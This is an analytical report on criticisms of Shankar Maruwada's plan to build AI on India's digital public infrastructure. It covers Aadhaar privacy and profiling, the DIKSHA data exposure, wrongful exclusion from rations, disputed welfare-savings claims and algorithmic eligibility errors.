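# Criticisms of Shankar Maruwada's plan to build AI on India's digital public infrastructure, and the replies

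## What does Maruwada propose, and whom do the critics address?

Shankar Maruwada is the chief executive of the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit organisation that develops shared digital systems for schools, farms and public services. He was previously on the founding team of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system in which more than 1.4 billion people hold a number. Maruwada argues that artificial intelligence should reach India's population the way Aadhaar and the country's instant-payment system did, through common public systems and rules that governments and firms build on. Critics say those earlier systems exposed personal data, cut some people off from welfare, gave a small network too much influence and served private firms in the name of the public. Few of these critics mention Maruwada. They criticise Aadhaar, the government, or Nandan Nilekani, the software billionaire who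 led the Aadhaar project and later started EkStep with Maruwada.

Maruwada's job in Aadhaar was to get people to sign up. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 to run the system, and Maruwada, who had co-founded the data-analytics company Marketics, became its head of demand generation and communication. He also chose the name Aadhaar, according to Early Childhood Matters' profile *Shankar Maruwada*. The word means "foundation" in some Indian languages, as the economist Reetika Khera (2019) explains in *Aadhaar*. In 2015 Maruwada founded the EkStep foundation with Nandan and Rohini Nilekani. EkStep built DIKSHA, the education ministry's online learning platform, and handed it to the government in 2021, as EkStep's director David Menezes recounts in StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*. Maruwada now sits on an expert council on digital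 infrastructure at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

### Aadhaar, UPI and digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and firms build services. In *Digital Public Goods for Education*, Maruwada (2023) says DPI should also be a public good that helps private firms grow, prevents digital monopolies and protects everyone's rights. Much of the dispute is about whether Aadhaar and its successors meet that standard.

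To enrol in Aadhaar, a resident gives fingerprints and other biometric data, along with personal details such as name and address. UIDAI stores these in a central database and issues a 12-digit number. Later, when that person wants a food ration or a bank account, the shop or bank sends the number and a fresh fingerprint to UIDAI, which checks whether they match. This is called authentication. UIDAI had issued 100 million numbers by September 2011 and a billion by 2016, according to Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025), a critical history of Indian DPI.

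The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which dates from 2016, lets people send money instantly from one bank account to another by phone. It carries about 20 billion transactions a month. Both systems have a single shared core, with many public and private services built on top.

### The argument from Aadhaar to AI

Maruwada made the case to American readers in a commentary for Fortune magazine on 30 December 2025. His co-author, Angela Chitkara, advises companies on governance and has also worked on the Aadhaar project. In *AI adoption at scale is hard*, Maruwada and Chitkara (2025) begin by observing that money is pouring into chips and models while many organisations struggle to change how they work. They argue that adoption is proving harder than invention, as it once did with electricity.

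To explain why, they borrow the economist Douglass North's distinction between institutions and organisations. Institutions are a society's rules, standards, incentives and lines of accountability, and organisations are the banks, ministries and firms that act within those rules. A new technology spreads when institutions make it safe to use and organisations rebuild their routines around it. Their historical example is chemistry. Germany pioneered the industry, but the United States created the discipline of chemical engineering and applied it from cars to food. Maruwada and Chitkara also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economic leadership goes to the countries that put a technology to wide use, whoever invented it.

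Their modern example is Aadhaar. Biometric scanning was already old when the project began, but they argue that the arrangement around it was new: UIDAI set the standards and took on the risk, while banks and agencies built the check into their daily work, so individuals did not have to judge the technology's reliability themselves. They also give an estimate of half a trillion dollars in savings. In their view, most AI projects lack this arrangement, so nobody clearly answers for mistakes and users have to decide alone when to trust an output. They conclude that AI will create value only when institutions take on the uncertainty, that the best systems will "look ordinary", and that the economically important race is to spread AI through everyday work.

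The general claim about adoption is plausible, and EkStep's own strategists report the same pattern. In Singh, Kapoor and Lall's *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale* (2026), a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India, Shalini Kapoor of EkStep and Tanvi Lall of its offshoot People+ai draw on more than 1,000 uses of AI in 25 countries. They say many of these never get past controlled trials, for reasons such as fragmented workflows, short-lived funding and safety work that starts too late.

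Aadhaar is shakier proof, because trust was not the only reason it spread. Enrolment was officially voluntary, but according to Phenomenal World, welfare agencies stopped offering other ways to claim benefits, and hundreds of millions of people enrolled. UPI also got a push in November 2016, when the government cancelled banknotes that made up 86 percent of the currency by value. Within two months, the number of digital payments had risen sixfold. Maruwada and Chitkara mention neither episode. If compulsion drove much of the adoption, Aadhaar is weaker evidence that good institutions will bring AI to a billion people who are free to ignore it.

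### A hundred pathways

EkStep's practical programme is more modest than what the Fortune article proposes. In a March 2026 note, *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030*, EkStep Foundation and partners including Anthropic and the Gates Foundation commit to producing 100 "diffusion pathways" by the end of the decade. A diffusion pathway is a record of one AI deployment, written for the next organisation that wants to do something similar. Each must include a playbook and a toolkit. The playbook covers who had to be involved, which design choices mattered and how the project kept people's trust. The toolkit contains things the next organisation can reuse directly, such as code, tests, training materials and safety guardrails. It should also list known failures and the conditions under which an operator should pause the system.

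The aim is to stop every ministry and cooperative from learning the same lessons at its own expense. EkStep says that technology is only about 30 percent of what an AI service needs to reach a large population, and that the other 70 percent is data, language support, staff, accountability and coordination. Menezes gives the same split as an estimate, and it should probably be read as one. A pathway counts towards the hundred once another organisation could use it as a genuine starting point, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

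The fullest example so far is MahaVISTAAR, an advice service for farmers in the state of Maharashtra. The state government built it in nine months with 30 partner organisations. Farmers ask about topics such as weather, pesticides and market prices, and the system answers from government-authorised data, so that a farmer who gets bad advice knows which institution to approach. The builders had to make it work across dialects of Marathi and to catch dangerous errors, such as a wrong dosage, before launch. It began as a smartphone app with a few hundred queries a day. Use rose sharply only after the team turned it into a voice helpline that works on basic phones. Menezes puts the figure at roughly 10,000 queries a day, StratNewsGlobal reports.

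EkStep also states that over 3 million of the state's 16 million farmers use the service. At 10,000 queries a day, 3 million users would each ask only about one question every ten months. The two figures may count different things. For example, the 3 million may include everyone who has ever tried any version, while the 10,000 may cover only current calls to the helpline. The daily figure is the better guide to how much farmers rely on the service.

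### Three meanings of "built on DPI"

Nothing in that description of MahaVISTAAR requires Aadhaar, because a helpline can tell a caller when to spray cotton without knowing who is calling. This matters because people use "AI built on DPI" to mean three different things.

**An AI that uses the identity and data systems** looks up who a person is, reads their records and perhaps sets off a payment. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records Hans Wijayasuriya, who spoke for Sri Lanka's government at the February summit, describing how this might work. An AI system would choose which government databases and services to call on for each citizen's situation, whereas older software could handle only four or five fixed scenarios. He also warned that bias and opacity in a system of that scale would cause equally widespread harm.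 Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure* reports that a proposal called Doot goes further and would give each citizen a personal AI agent on top of India's DPI.

**Using the delivery channels.** The AI reaches people through phone lines, state departments, cooperatives and field workers they already deal with. MahaVISTAAR's farm advice is an example. Such a service may also need to identify its users. MahaVISTAAR's national counterpart, Bharat-VISTAAR, is meant to help farmers reach central government schemes, and a helpline has to know who a caller is to check on that person's subsidy.

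One way to build on DPI is to copy its method of organisation, which means using common standards, reusable parts, and a body that is responsible for the whole. The AI need not connect to any existing system. The Fortune article and the pathways programme argue mainly for this approach. Kapur and Narayanan (2026) object to it in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, advising governments to learn from DPI but not to treat it as a complete blueprint for public investment in AI.

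An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Suppose a thief copies Aadhaar records. That is a strong reason to keep AI agents away from such records, but not to shut an anonymous advice line. If a department closes its office counter once the advice line opens, people who cannot use the line lose out, however secure the database is. Even if security and access were perfect, critics could still complain that too few people write the standards.

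### How Indian policy took up the idea

The Indian government has endorsed the version that raises the most questions about data. Its IT ministry launched the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The committee that drafted them recommends integrating AI with DPI and using its "identity databases, data exchanges, authentication capabilities, and payment systems". It expects DPI to bring privacy and security "by design", and it sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* interprets the recommendation as integration with Aadhaar. That seems a fair reading, since the foreword to the guidelines lists Aadhaar first among India's DPI platforms.

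A white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser followed on 29 December, one day before the Fortune article. Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, proposes a "DPI approach" for people who build AI. It would apply DPI's method of organisation to computing power, datasets and models, so that a start-up or a university could use them without owning them. The work would start with simple steps such as directories and access rules, and move later to shared data systems based on consent. Jain warns that a badly designed access layer could create new bottlenecks or shut out smaller institutions. The paper acknowledges input from EkStep staff and states that it is not formal policy. SFLC.in's *DPI*, a critique from an Indian digital-rights group, treats the white paper as a restatement of the guidelines' ambitions. The two documents overlap, but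 cheap computing for start-ups does not carry the same risks as an AI system with access to identity records.

### Whom the critics address

Criticism that names Maruwada is hard to find. The closest example concerns communication, his former job at UIDAI. Counterview's *Aadhaar a Govt of India marketing success* (2017) reports an interview in which Khera, a prominent opponent of Aadhaar, conceded that its marketing as a "pro-poor, anti-corruption programme has been hugely successful". Khera complained that this image survived despite contrary evidence because vulnerable people seldom reach the mainstream media. The complaint relates to Maruwada's work, but by then he had left to found EkStep, and the campaign was the government's.

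Nilekani draws far more criticism than Maruwada. He chaired UIDAI, wrote a book about governing through technology, and still promotes the idea. IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026) reported his saying in October 2026 that India would lead in how AI reaches people on a large scale. The objections to him are as old as Aadhaar. In 2009 the economist R. Ramakumar argued that Aadhaar threatened privacy, relied on fallible technology, cost too much, and might be a ploy to undermine the welfare system. The Wire's *How Nandan Nilekani and Technocrats Saw the Unique Identity Programme* covers this history. Other critics focus on the system more than on any person. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, the computer scientist Banerjee (2026) criticizes Aadhaar's design and disputes the savings claimed for it. The lawyer Usha Ramanathan, a longtime critic of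 Aadhaar, has turned to the idea of "AI for development" in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group.

This criticism bears on Maruwada's plan mainly because he used Aadhaar as his evidence. If UIDAI did not carry the risk of failure, the model he proposes for AI is flawed, whoever designed the database. The Hard Copy also describes "a significant overlap" between EkStep's leaders and the team that built Aadhaar, and the government's guidelines would connect AI to the systems being criticized. But Maruwada is not answerable for everything that went wrong with Aadhaar. He ran its communications, and UIDAI is responsible for answering questions about its records or fingerprint checks.

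## Does it put personal data at risk?

Critics of Aadhaar use the word "privacy" for several dangers. One is profiling, where somebody combines records from separate databases to learn things about a person that no single database shows. Another is a leak, where data reaches people who should not have it. A third is reuse, where an organisation collects data for one purpose and uses it for another, such as advertising. A system that protects data well from leaks can still make profiling easy.

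### One number in many databases

Suppose a ration office, a hospital and a bank each keep a file on the same woman. Without a shared number, anyone who wants to combine the files has to match them by name, address and date of birth, and clerks spell names differently. Mismatches make this difficult across hundreds of millions of people. If all three organisations have stored her Aadhaar number, a simple database query can match the files exactly, and a thief or official can run it without her fingerprints. Usha Ramanathan was already asking about combined data in 2009.

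R. S. Sharma, a former director general of UIDAI, replied to this worry at a book launch that Founding Fuel reported on. "It is one way linkage," he said. The bank knows a customer's Aadhaar number, but UIDAI does not know the customer's account number. He said the designers chose this structure to prevent profiling. Nilekani had made the same argument in a May 2017 interview with Peermohamed and Krishnan, *Aadhaar has become a whipping boy*.

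This is mostly right about what UIDAI sees. The official law report of the Supreme Court of India's 2018 Aadhaar case, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, describes what happens when an organisation checks someone's identity. UIDAI receives codes for the organisation and the device, but not the location, purpose or details of the transaction, and answers yes or no. UIDAI may not know what a customer did at a bank, but it can tell from the organisation's code which bank made the request, and a long series of requests would show which organisations a person deals with.

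The bigger problem is that Sharma's reply covers only UIDAI. One-way linkage does not stop the ration office and the bank, which both hold the number, from combining their own files. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud raised this risk in a 2018 dissent, writing that once every database contains the number, it becomes "a bridge across discreet data silos", and anyone with access can reconstruct a person's life, The Hindu reported. The majority answered that the information stays in separate silos and that the law prohibits merging them, but a legal ban does not remove the ability to merge them, which was Chandrachud's concern.

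Before the ruling, Peermohamed and Krishnan asked Nilekani whether the government could use all the data it was linking. He called it "a valid concern" and said it needed a legal and oversight process. Aadhaar's designers limited what the centre can learn, but protection against everyone else depends mainly on law.

### Who may use Aadhaar

The court case began in 2012 with a petition from K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge. Older rulings had left it unclear whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy, so the court sent that question to a bench of nine judges, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Fundamental Right to Privacy*. In August 2017 they held unanimously that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21 of the constitution, SFLC.in's *Supreme Court upholds Right to Privacy as a Fundamental Right* reports. Inforrm (2017), a media-law blog,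 read the judgment as requiring the government to set up a data protection regime. The nine judges left a smaller bench to rule on Aadhaar itself.

That bench upheld Aadhaar for welfare in September 2018, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and Another versus Union of India and Others*, with Justice A. K. Sikri (2018) writing for the majority. It held that the government could require Aadhaar from people claiming publicly funded benefits, because the system collected little information and the benefits supported human dignity. But it allowed UIDAI to keep records of identity checks for only six months, instead of the five years the regulations had allowed.

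The majority was much stricter about private companies. Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act had let "any body corporate or person" check identities through Aadhaar based on a contract with the customer. The judges struck this part down. They reasoned that a contract is not a law, and that the section would allow firms to exploit people's biometric and personal details commercially. They also rejected the rule that forced people to link Aadhaar to their bank accounts, which they found disproportionate.

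Parliament responded in July 2019 with *The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, 2019*, published in The Gazette of India. The Act deleted Section 57, but it also created new ways for organisations that meet UIDAI's privacy and security standards to check identities. They may do so if another Act of Parliament permits it, or if the central government approves the purpose "in the interest of State". Phone companies and banks also regained access. PRS Legislative Research, which summarises Indian bills, noted that they could verify customers through Aadhaar, a passport or other approved documents.

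On paper, the 2019 Act deals fairly well with the court's objection to compulsion. Customers must give informed consent, and an organisation that asks for Aadhaar has to offer another way to prove identity, unless an Act of Parliament makes the check mandatory. The 2019 Act also addressed profiling by creating a "virtual identity" that people can use in place of the real number. A firm that holds only this substitute cannot match it to records that use the real number. But UIDAI decides which organisations may use the real number, and the Act does not erase numbers that others have already stored.

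Parliament followed the majority less closely on national security disclosures. The majority wanted a more senior official to approve them and a judge to take part in the decision. The amendment raised the official's required rank but did not require a judge.

The government widened private use of Aadhaar authentication again on 31 January 2025. Under The Gazette of India's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), any company can submit a proposal to the relevant ministry. If the ministry thinks the purpose qualifies and is in the interest of the state, it forwards the proposal, UIDAI examines it, and the government can then authorise the company. One purpose that now qualifies on its own is "promoting ease of living of residents", which the earlier rules mentioned only as a general aim, next to preventing leakage of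 public funds. The government expects the change to help customers of e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health businesses, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025).

The change does not formally restore Section 57, since a company now needs government approval under rules that rest on an Act, and a private contract is no longer enough. But the court's majority accepted the intrusion on privacy because Aadhaar helped poor people get food and other benefits, and checking in to a hotel is a very different purpose. Lawyers at Khaitan & Co, writing in Mondaq's *Aadhaar Authentication for Private Entities*, welcomed the potential savings but called the approval criteria "ambiguous" and left open whether the change fits the court's ruling. Almost any convenient service makes life easier, so the limit depends on how strictly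 officials apply it.

Those officials have mixed incentives. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) critique of the project's design pointed out that UIDAI earns fees when private bodies check identities, yet also decides how to deal with breaches. The 2019 Act made one improvement that the majority had asked for, which was to let individuals take certain offences to court. It also introduced civil penalties of up to 10 million rupees, but only UIDAI can start the inquiry that leads to a penalty, and an officer it appoints decides the case.

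### Leaks, and the case of DIKSHA

Data can leak without anyone breaking into UIDAI's central database. In 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, reported that 130 million Aadhaar identities had leaked. Nilekani told Peermohamed and Krishnan that "these are not leaks", because governments were publishing lists of welfare recipients to comply with transparency law. That explains why the names and payments were public, but not why anyone checking for corruption would need the recipients' identity numbers. Nilekani accepted that governments should avoid revealing personally identifiable information.

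The case closest to Maruwada concerns DIKSHA, the school platform that EkStep built for the education ministry. During the pandemic it became the ministry's main way of teaching children online, and some state education ministries gave teachers quotas for getting pupils to download the app. Human Rights Watch (2022) found that the app could collect a child's precise location, with the date and time, and that it sent children's data to Google for advertising. The group argued that children could not meaningfully consent because the government had told them to use the app.

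DIKSHA was one of many education products to raise privacy concerns. Counterview's *Surveillance?* (2022) reported that Human Rights Watch had examined 163 government-endorsed education products and judged that 145 of them endangered or violated children's privacy. The ministry denied that DIKSHA collected precise locations or used data commercially. It did not explain why the app was able to collect precise locations or why it contained an advertising tracker.

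In January 2023, WIRED magazine reported that DIKSHA had left the data of nearly 600,000 students and more than a million teachers open on the internet. Human Rights Watch analysed the records and described them in *Indian Government App Exposed Children’s Personal Data* (2023). The records covered every state from March 2020 to December 2022 and included children's names, schools, districts and test scores, along with partly hidden phone numbers and email addresses. According to Abidi's *Diksha app exposes data of over 16L Indian teachers and students*, the counts came from just two of the thousands of files on the server, so the true total may be higher.

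According to Abidi's account of WIRED's reporting, a British security researcher found the server in June 2022 and emailed DIKSHA's support team, but got no answer. The education ministry did not respond to WIRED. The server went offline only after the magazine sent links to Deepika Mogilishetty, EkStep's chief of policy and partnerships. Mogilishetty said that EkStep maintained the app but that the ministry dictated its security and data policies.

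Human Rights Watch's *Indian Government Moves to Remedy Its Violation of Children's Privacy* records that the government announced a third-party security audit and promised better protection. Amarendra Behera, joint director of the agency that owns DIKSHA, described EkStep as "managing the technical operations" and said the agency had asked it to store users' data securely. EkStep denied operating the app. It said that it had supported DIKSHA for many years and that the ministry was responsible for both setting policy and implementing security.

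EkStep's point about authority is reasonable, since a foundation should not decide how a government treats schoolchildren's data, and Human Rights Watch also placed the ultimate responsibility on the government. But securing a server is a separate job from setting policy, and whoever maintains the software is often best placed to notice that a server is open. The timing also weakens EkStep's reply. Abidi reports that Google had indexed more than 100 files from the server by October 2018, while EkStep's own director dates the handover of DIKSHA to 2021. The server was therefore reachable when EkStep still had a large part in the project, although the exposed student records are from later years.

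DIKSHA raises a problem for Maruwada's argument that institutions should carry the risks of AI for their users. Pupils had little choice about using the system, and when it failed, the agency and the foundation disagreed about who ran it. EkStep could improve on this by requiring every diffusion pathway to name, before launch, the organisation that secures the servers and the person who answers reports of a fault.

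### What AI adds

DIKSHA's files contained test scores, whereas an AI advice service can record what people say. A farmer who calls about a crop might mention a debt, or an illness after spraying pesticide, and the service might keep both the recording and a transcript. Even if the service never asks for an Aadhaar number, it will often receive the caller's phone number, which the phone company can connect to a verified identity. So a helpline like MahaVISTAAR could build up sensitive records about identifiable people without using an identity database.

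Reuse is the hardest danger to manage here, because there are good reasons to keep the conversations. Developers need to read some of them to find mistakes in the advice. Lenders, insurers and pesticide sellers would also be interested in the same records. Bar and Bench reported that Chandrachud called unauthorised secondary use "perhaps the greatest risk" that biometric technology poses to control over personal information. The concern applies at least as well to transcripts. A sensible policy would remove phone numbers early, delete recordings after a fixed period and forbid commercial use. These rules would cost little compared with building the service.

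AI may also make profiling easier. A language model can often tell that two differently spelled names belong to one person, so keeping databases separate offers less protection, even if they share no common ID number. Some proposed systems, such as the one Sri Lanka's official described at the February summit, are designed to read across databases. Such a system could assemble a profile in answer to a single question, even if the databases stayed formally separate. The 2018 majority dismissed the danger of profiling because the data sat in separate silos. That reasoning would be much less reassuring if the government connected AI to identity databases and data exchanges, as its own guidelines recommend.

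### The data protection law

The Aadhaar Act restricts the reuse of identity information, but a farmer's question about cotton is not identity information. Protecting it takes a general data protection law, which Nilekani has long wanted. He told Peermohamed and Krishnan that he wrote to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, in 2010 to ask for such a law. In 2017 he called for one again, with judges and parliament overseeing surveillance. This was good advice, but UIDAI enrolled most of the population without waiting for the law.

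Parliament finally passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government issued rules in 2025. The lawyer Bhumi Sharma explains in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (2026) that the main operational rules take effect only on 13 May 2027. The government is still adjusting the regime. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that an order that year clarified the requirements for data audits and for consent on behalf of children. Both requirements would matter to a platform like DIKSHA.

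The law may protect personal data least in government services, and governments will run many of the AI services in Maruwada's plan. Human Rights Watch warned in *India Data Protection Bill Fosters State Surveillance* (2022) that nothing in the draft bill would prevent a repeat of DIKSHA's violations. The Act as passed lets the central government exempt state bodies of its choosing on grounds that include security and public order. A farm helpline seems an unlikely candidate, but the government could more plausibly exempt a police or intelligence agency that wanted the helpline's records.

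Enforcement has barely begun. A rule that took effect on 13 November 2026 lets companies apply to become consent managers, the intermediaries through which people will give and withdraw permission to use their data. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) notes that these companies must apply to the Data Protection Board. The ministry advertised for the Board's chairperson and four members in May but had not finalised any of the appointments by 14 November, according to *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

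## Will people be wrongly denied services?

Maruwada and Chitkara wrote of Aadhaar that "Individuals did not have to judge reliability on their own". Usha Ramanathan said the opposite in her 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute: "It was up to people to make it work." She was criticising the Aadhaar project and Nilekani, not Maruwada.

The two statements may describe different people. An identity check can fail by accepting an impostor or by refusing the right person. If a bank accepts an impostor after UIDAI has confirmed a match, the bank can say that it followed UIDAI's standards, and an institution has taken on some of the risk. If the machine refuses a woman who is the person named on the ration card, she goes home without her grain. Refusing a benefit or service to someone entitled to it is called an exclusion error.

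### How a household loses its ration

*Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (Mudliar, 2026) draws on about a decade of fieldwork to describe how the check works in rural Rajasthan. Each month someone from the household takes the ration card to the shop. The dealer connects a machine to the internet, enters the card number and selects a family member, who puts a finger on the scanner. If the print matches, the machine releases the grain. After three failures, the dealer can send a code to the phone number linked to that person's Aadhaar. If neither method works, the household gets nothing that month.

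Any of these steps can fail. When the connection drops, people wait or come back another day, and a farm labourer who waits loses wages. Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, which can make scans fail, and after three failures a person may have to wait several hours or even a day to try again. The phone code helps only if the family pays to keep the number active and the phone is at home, but the main earner often takes it with them. If a clerk has spelled a name differently in two databases, the family may have to visit several offices to correct it and can lose the benefit until then.

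Many families get around worn fingerprints by sending a child for the fingerprint check. Mudliar obtained official data showing that households below the poverty line relied on children disproportionately often, and those children can miss several days of school a month. UIDAI would record these visits as successful matches, so even an accurate count of failures would leave out the missed school days.

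Ramanathan's complaint that the project has no feedback loop is a little too strong. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she said that the designers started with fingerprints, added iris scans, and then made a supposedly optional phone number necessary for many purposes. They evidently noticed that fingerprints were not enough. But requiring a phone number solved their problem by giving poor households another bill to pay, which supports her main point about who has to make the system work.

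Small failure rates can also affect a lot of people. Suppose 100 million households collect rations every month and the check wrongly refuses 1 percent of them. One million households go without rations that month. Over a year, about 11 million households miss at least one month if the failures are random, but if the same labourers fail every time, one million households miss all twelve. The failure rate is 1 percent in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how badly any household is hurt.

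Aadhaar already operates at this scale. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) puts the current volume at around 100 million checks a day for all purposes. A 1 percent failure rate would mean a million refusals a day, although many people would succeed on a second try.

### The evidence from Jharkhand

The strongest evidence on Aadhaar and food comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied two reforms there. The first required a fingerprint check at ration shops. The state introduced it across 132 sub-districts in a random order, so the economists could compare areas that had the check with areas that did not yet have it.

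The second reform, reconciliation, began in 2017. The government used the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and reduced the next delivery by that amount. Nobody randomised this reform, so other causes are harder to rule out, but the economists said they were equally confident in both results.

The fingerprint check did not reduce leakage, meaning welfare money or goods that fail to reach the people entitled to them. Muralidharan and colleagues reported this in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a series of exchanges with their critics. They put the increase in exclusion at 2.4 percent, concentrated among households that had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar when the reform began. Collecting rations also became more costly.

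Leakage fell after reconciliation, but people also received less food. A dealer who had already sold the missing grain got a smaller delivery and could pass the shortage on to customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Some may have lost a month of benefits and others much more.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020), in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, saw the result for fingerprint checks as confirmation of their earlier finding of "pain without gain". They disagreed with Muralidharan and colleagues about how much credit biometrics deserved for the later fall in corruption. In a rejoinder on Ideas for India, the critics pointed out that leakage in the comparison areas had already fallen to about 20 percent by early 2017, before those areas had the check. They added that at most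 3 percent of ration cards were fake, and that earlier reforms had reduced leakage without any obvious increase in exclusion.

The low number of fake cards seems to be the deciding factor in Jharkhand. A fingerprint check catches people who claim somebody else's ration, and there were few of them. As Banerjee observes, it cannot stop a dealer from checking the right customer's fingerprint and then handing over too little grain.

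Banerjee also cites a randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh, covering roughly 19 million people, in which biometric smartcards reduced both leakage and payment delays. That programme predated Aadhaar and used a separate state database, so the trial is good evidence for biometric payments but weaker evidence for Aadhaar.

Defenders of Aadhaar can point to its popularity. Dalberg's *State of Aadhaar 2019* covered more than 167,000 people through a short survey of 147,868 households and a set of longer interviews. About 92 percent were satisfied with Aadhaar. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, summarised the findings as showing that Aadhaar clearly benefits most people, but that "a small minority" are denied welfare or excluded from it.

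Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity, supported the survey. Global Voices' *#MarginalizedAadhaar* (2020) criticised it for leaving out surveillance and privacy risks. Neither point makes the 92 percent satisfaction figure implausible, but satisfaction is the wrong measure for this objection, because most people can be happy with a system that sometimes denies a few people food. The survey helps show how common a problem is across India, while the Jharkhand trial is better evidence of what the fingerprint check itself caused.

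The worst allegations concern deaths. In an interview with Joy for Deccan Herald, Reetika Khera described the death of Santoshi, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand. Khera said that the girl's family had been unable to link its ration card to Aadhaar, so the authorities had cancelled it as "bogus". State officials attributed Santoshi's death to malaria. Khera also blamed compulsory fingerprint checks for close to ten deaths in the state.

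A cancelled card is much easier to verify than a cause of death, particularly since hunger makes illness more dangerous. These cases show that a household with no savings may be unable to wait for an official to correct a mistake, but they cannot show how many people Aadhaar has harmed.

### The half-trillion-dollar saving

Maruwada and Chitkara credit Aadhaar with saving half a trillion dollars, but they give no source, and the figure is about ten times what the Indian government claims. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that direct benefit transfers, which are welfare payments sent straight to people's bank accounts, and "other governance reforms" had saved about 4.31 trillion rupees (roughly $50 billion) up to the 2023–24 financial year.

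Other official claims are similar or smaller. Prime Minister Narendra Modi cited a figure of nearly 5 trillion rupees in October 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Digital India plugged welfare leakages* (2026). Biometric Update's *Indian government official claims $29B in savings from Aadhaar* reported a lower figure from Amitabh Kant, then head of NITI Aayog. Nilekani once told a World Bank panel that Aadhaar had saved about $9 billion, The Quint reported.

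The half-trillion may be the total amount paid out rather than the amount saved. IANS's *'Direct Benefit Transfer' transforms welfare delivery* (2026) reports the finance ministry's statement that the system had transferred more than 50 trillion rupees (between $500 billion and $600 billion) and prevented 4.31 trillion rupees in leakage. This explanation is a guess, but Banerjee recounts that Khera traced another widely cited savings figure to its source and found that money transferred had been confused with fraud eliminated. Alternatively, Maruwada and Chitkara may be including gains outside welfare, such as cheaper identity checks for banks, since they write of savings "across the economy". They would then need to publish the calculation.

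The government's smaller number is also doubtful. The Press Information Bureau's *India's DBT* (2025) promoted an estimate of 3.48 trillion rupees from the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, which used data from 2009 to 2024. That is about a fifth lower than the finance ministry's figure for what seems to be nearly the same period.

The bigger problem is what the government counts as a saving. Suppose officials strike a widow off the list for a pension of 1,000 rupees a month because her records do not match. The government then spends 12,000 rupees less a year. If it assumes that every name it removes is fake, it will report that money as leakage prevented, even though she was entitled to it.

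*Spurious Claims of Giant Fiscal Savings; Grim Realities*, by the Indian research group RUPE, argues that the government makes this assumption for ration cards, cooking-gas connections and rural job cards. It adds that many of the deletions happened before Aadhaar, through simpler methods such as dropping inactive users.

The assumption that deleted ration cards were fake was badly wrong in Jharkhand. The Wire reported that close to 88 percent of the cards the state deleted belonged to genuine households, according to a sample survey by the economists who ran the fingerprint study. Some of those households may have moved away or become ineligible, so the share of wrongful deletions may be somewhat lower.

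Welfare schemes are still removing large numbers of people. Business Today's *92 lakh beneficiaries removed from Maharashtra’s Ladki Bahin Yojana after verification* (2026) reported in July that a cash scheme in Maharashtra had dropped 9.2 million people. Officials estimated that those people had received about 140 billion rupees. To know how much of that was leakage, somebody would have to visit a random sample of them and check who had been entitled to the money.

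### When software decides who qualifies

SFLC.in asks how the government will keep AI from worsening exclusion when Aadhaar still suffers from authentication failures, database errors and poor connections. The group gives no example of an AI system worsening exclusion. Two Indian systems, neither built by EkStep, suggest how this might happen.

The first is Samagra Vedika, which Posidex Technologies built for the state of Telangana. It matches records from separate government databases to form a profile of each household, which officials use to judge who qualifies for welfare. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 on a woman who lost her food ration because the system had wrongly matched her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled ration cards, and at least 7.5 percent of the cancellations were found to be wrong.

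This kind of error can be harder to fix than a failed fingerprint scan. The woman at the ration shop knows that the scanner rejected her finger, but someone an algorithm has classified as a car owner may hear only that the card is no longer valid, and then has to prove that she does not own a car.

The second is the Poshan Tracker, an app for India's village childcare centres. The Ministry of Women and Child Development launched it through the government's National e-Governance Division. Since July 2025, workers have had to match a mother's face with a stored photograph before giving her take-home nutrition rations. Workers have complained of failed matches and weak connections, as ration dealers did about fingerprint checks. Their complaints are not enough to establish how often the check fails. The ministry could help answer that by publishing the number of failed matches and following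 up with the women who left without food.

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Paola Galvez Callirgos of the ethics organisation Globethics described similar failures abroad, according to Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). She said a farm worker in Peru had lost a food subsidy because an algorithm rejected her worn fingerprints. She also cited the Dutch welfare scandal, in which authorities wrongly flagged migrant families as fraud risks.

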